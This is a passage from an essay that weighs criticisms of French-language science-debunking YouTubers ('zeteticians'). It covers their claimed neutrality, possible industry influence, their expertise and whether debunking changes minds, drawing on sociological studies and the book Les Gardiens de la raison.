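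GM crops are a better test of the objection. A farmer may accept that a modified maize is safe to eat and still oppose it, because the patent stops him from saving seed for the next year. A video about the rats in the Séralini study would help a shopper worried about cancer, but it would not address the farmer's concern. The same holds for the fishermen in the dispute over offshore wind.

### Neutrality

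*Le debunking sur YouTube* (Dauphin, 2023) provides better evidence about the newer generation. Dauphin, a sociologist, interviewed eleven video-makers between 2019 and 2021, about a quarter of the French-speaking sceptics he counted on YouTube. He also studied 50 videos and viewers' comments on them. He kept the interviewees anonymous, so his findings describe the group and don't establish anything definite about individual members. They are also better evidence of how the video-makers see their work than of its effect on viewers.

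Dauphin contrasts debunkers, who openly take sides, with journalistic fact-checkers, who claim to be impartial. His interviewees spoke of a "crusade" and a "fight", yet most considered themselves apolitical because they were siding with science. They can maintain this position on astrology or a flat Earth, where they all agree, but they split over GM crops, glyphosate and nuclear power, and even more sharply over gender. In *Succès et limites du debunking pour lutter contre la désinformation*, based on interviews with the same kind of video-maker, he also found that debunking united the group but that deciding what to cover caused tension.

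Bodin is harsher, arguing that zeteticians present their method as science itself, so anyone who criticises them appears to be attacking science. In his view, this lets them speak in the name of science without justifying their choice of concepts and evidence the way a researcher would have to.

Glyphosate shows how this can go wrong. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic", but the European Food Safety Authority judged it unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The cancer agency used published research and considered the weedkillers that farmers spray. The European authority also used manufacturers' unpublished studies and concentrated on pure glyphosate. A presenter who announces that "science" has cleared glyphosate has therefore chosen one body's approach without telling viewers. Toxicology also cannot settle how much remaining risk a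 country should accept.

But that doesn't make every position equally contestable. Geologists have no rival estimate that makes the Earth 6,000 years old, and a presenter who treats creationism as an open question misinforms viewers. Presenters can avoid false neutrality by telling viewers which of their conclusions rest on evidence and which on their own values.

Durand accepts part of this criticism in principle, since his channel has made videos about zeteticians' own errors. Applying the principle to a particular video is harder, because the presenter has to notice which of his assumptions a reasonable opponent would reject.

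Some people have used the language of zetetics for ends that most zeteticians dislike. Dauphin describes the Cercle Cobalt, a small far-right group that claims to practise zetetics while defending the idea of human races. He calls it marginal and says other far-right activists attack zetetics as left-wing. Bodin also reports online harassment and, more rarely, "rational" defences of racist remarks. He relies on his own observations and gives no count, so it is hard to tell how common these abuses are. These criticisms apply to the people who commit the abuses, not to Durand.

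### *Les Gardiens de la raison*

The best-known attack on this milieu is *Les Gardiens de la raison* ("The guardians of reason"), published in 2020 by the journalists Stéphane Foucart and Stéphane Horel and the sociologist Sylvain Laurens. In *La blouse ne fait pas le savant*, Houdart (2021) summarises their thesis that lobbyists who shelter behind non-governmental organisations increasingly exploit the defence of science and reason to benefit the industries that employ them.

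The three writers do not accuse everyone who defends science of bad faith. In a passage quoted in a review by Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, they say that a handful of intellectuals and scientists knowingly take part in a conservative political project that libertarian industrialists readily fund. They also write of "sincere zeteticians", a phrase Bodin borrows for people whose aims the interest groups betray. Inf'OGM strongly supports the analysis but admits that the book contains some inaccuracies, omissions and errors among its hundreds of quotations.

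The argument about sincere people is more relevant to a YouTube channel. A pesticide company gains when a popular presenter mocks people who fear pesticides, whether or not it has paid him. The company would also benefit if he preferred easy targets, such as a campaigner who thinks all chemicals are poisonous, and never addressed a toxicologist with a serious concern.

However, an argument that helps a company can still be correct. The measles vaccine works, even though its manufacturers profit when parents vaccinate their children. To criticise Durand on these grounds, someone would have to identify a payment, a claim he got wrong in an industry's favour or a pattern in the subjects he avoids. Sartenaer, who thinks highly of zeteticians, concedes that they are not immune to abuses and refers his readers to a review of the book.

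### Expertise

Sartenaer also sets out the case that zeteticians lack the expertise for the judgments they make. Philosophers who study when to trust what others say look for competence, honesty and a responsible attitude to evidence. Most online zeteticians have no training in scientific method, he writes, and he doubts that anyone can precisely define a single scientific method. Fans pay them, nobody has to review their videos before publication, and they usually have no backing from a university or learned society.

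Sartenaer then defends the zeteticians. In his own assessment, which is not based on a survey, the typical zetetician is well informed, is unwilling to flatter and constantly criticises his own work. Some belong to the Café des Sciences, an association of online science communicators with informal standards of quality. Sartenaer accepts that factual errors and conceptual muddles are inevitable in such a loosely regulated activity.

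Dauphin found, less reassuringly, that most of the video-makers had taught themselves science, and that their authority rested more on displaying hard work, honesty and transparency. It also grew with their subscriber numbers, which are a poor measure of accuracy. Blanchard (2025), who wrote a doctoral thesis on French-language science videos by people who fall between amateur and professional, has examined which of these makers count as legitimate.

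The objection applies only partly to Durand, who has a doctorate in biology. His training covers evolution well and vaccines reasonably well, but it gives him no special authority on pyramids, the existence of God or offshore wind. Working with people who have the relevant training, as he did for the vaccine video, would also help with the other subjects.

Viewers can also check some claims themselves. Anyone with a calculator can test whether the proportions of the Great Pyramid need a secret explanation, whatever the presenter's qualifications. Viewers depend on the presenter much more when he says that a hundred trials of a treatment, taken together, show no effect. For that kind of claim, he needs either training or a specialist's help.

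A diploma isn't enough either. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Didier Raoult, a prominent professor of infectious diseases in Marseille, promoted hydroxychloroquine directly to the public. Large randomised trials later found that it did not reduce deaths among hospitalised patients. Sartenaer credits online debunkers with explaining the possible weaknesses of Raoult's methods to a wide audience, in a medium where scientific institutions were almost absent.

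### Whether debunking changes minds

Some psychologists have reported a "backfire effect", in which people hold a cherished belief more strongly after seeing evidence against it. Sartenaer considers this a danger for debunking videos, especially when the presenter is condescending, but he thinks recent studies make it less worrying. They suggest that it helps to present the contrary facts and expose misleading rhetoric, as zeteticians try to do.

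The video-makers themselves told Dauphin that their videos rarely convert firm believers and may harden their beliefs, though they had more hope of persuading the undecided. Their income and encouragement come mainly from viewers who already agree with them and who enjoy confrontation. One interviewee with about 40,000 subscribers said that each of his two debunking videos had drawn between 300,000 and 500,000 views. Presenters may therefore lose subscribers if they are gentle with believers, but mockery will probably drive the believers away.

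Dauphin concludes that some debunkers do less to reduce misinformation than to unite a community of people who think they know better. His interviewees told him that on average about 85% of their viewers were men, and 70 to 80% were between 25 and 35, which suggests how narrow that community can be.

Durand doubts that patient, Socratic conversation can reach many people either. A video reaches far more, but it cannot listen to any of them.

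Several of Dauphin's interviewees were encouraged by messages from former conspiracy theorists thanking them for helping to change their minds. By the standards Durand teaches, these messages are anecdotes and therefore weak evidence. A better test would randomly assign undecided people to watch either a debunking video or something unrelated, then ask them about the claim a few months later.
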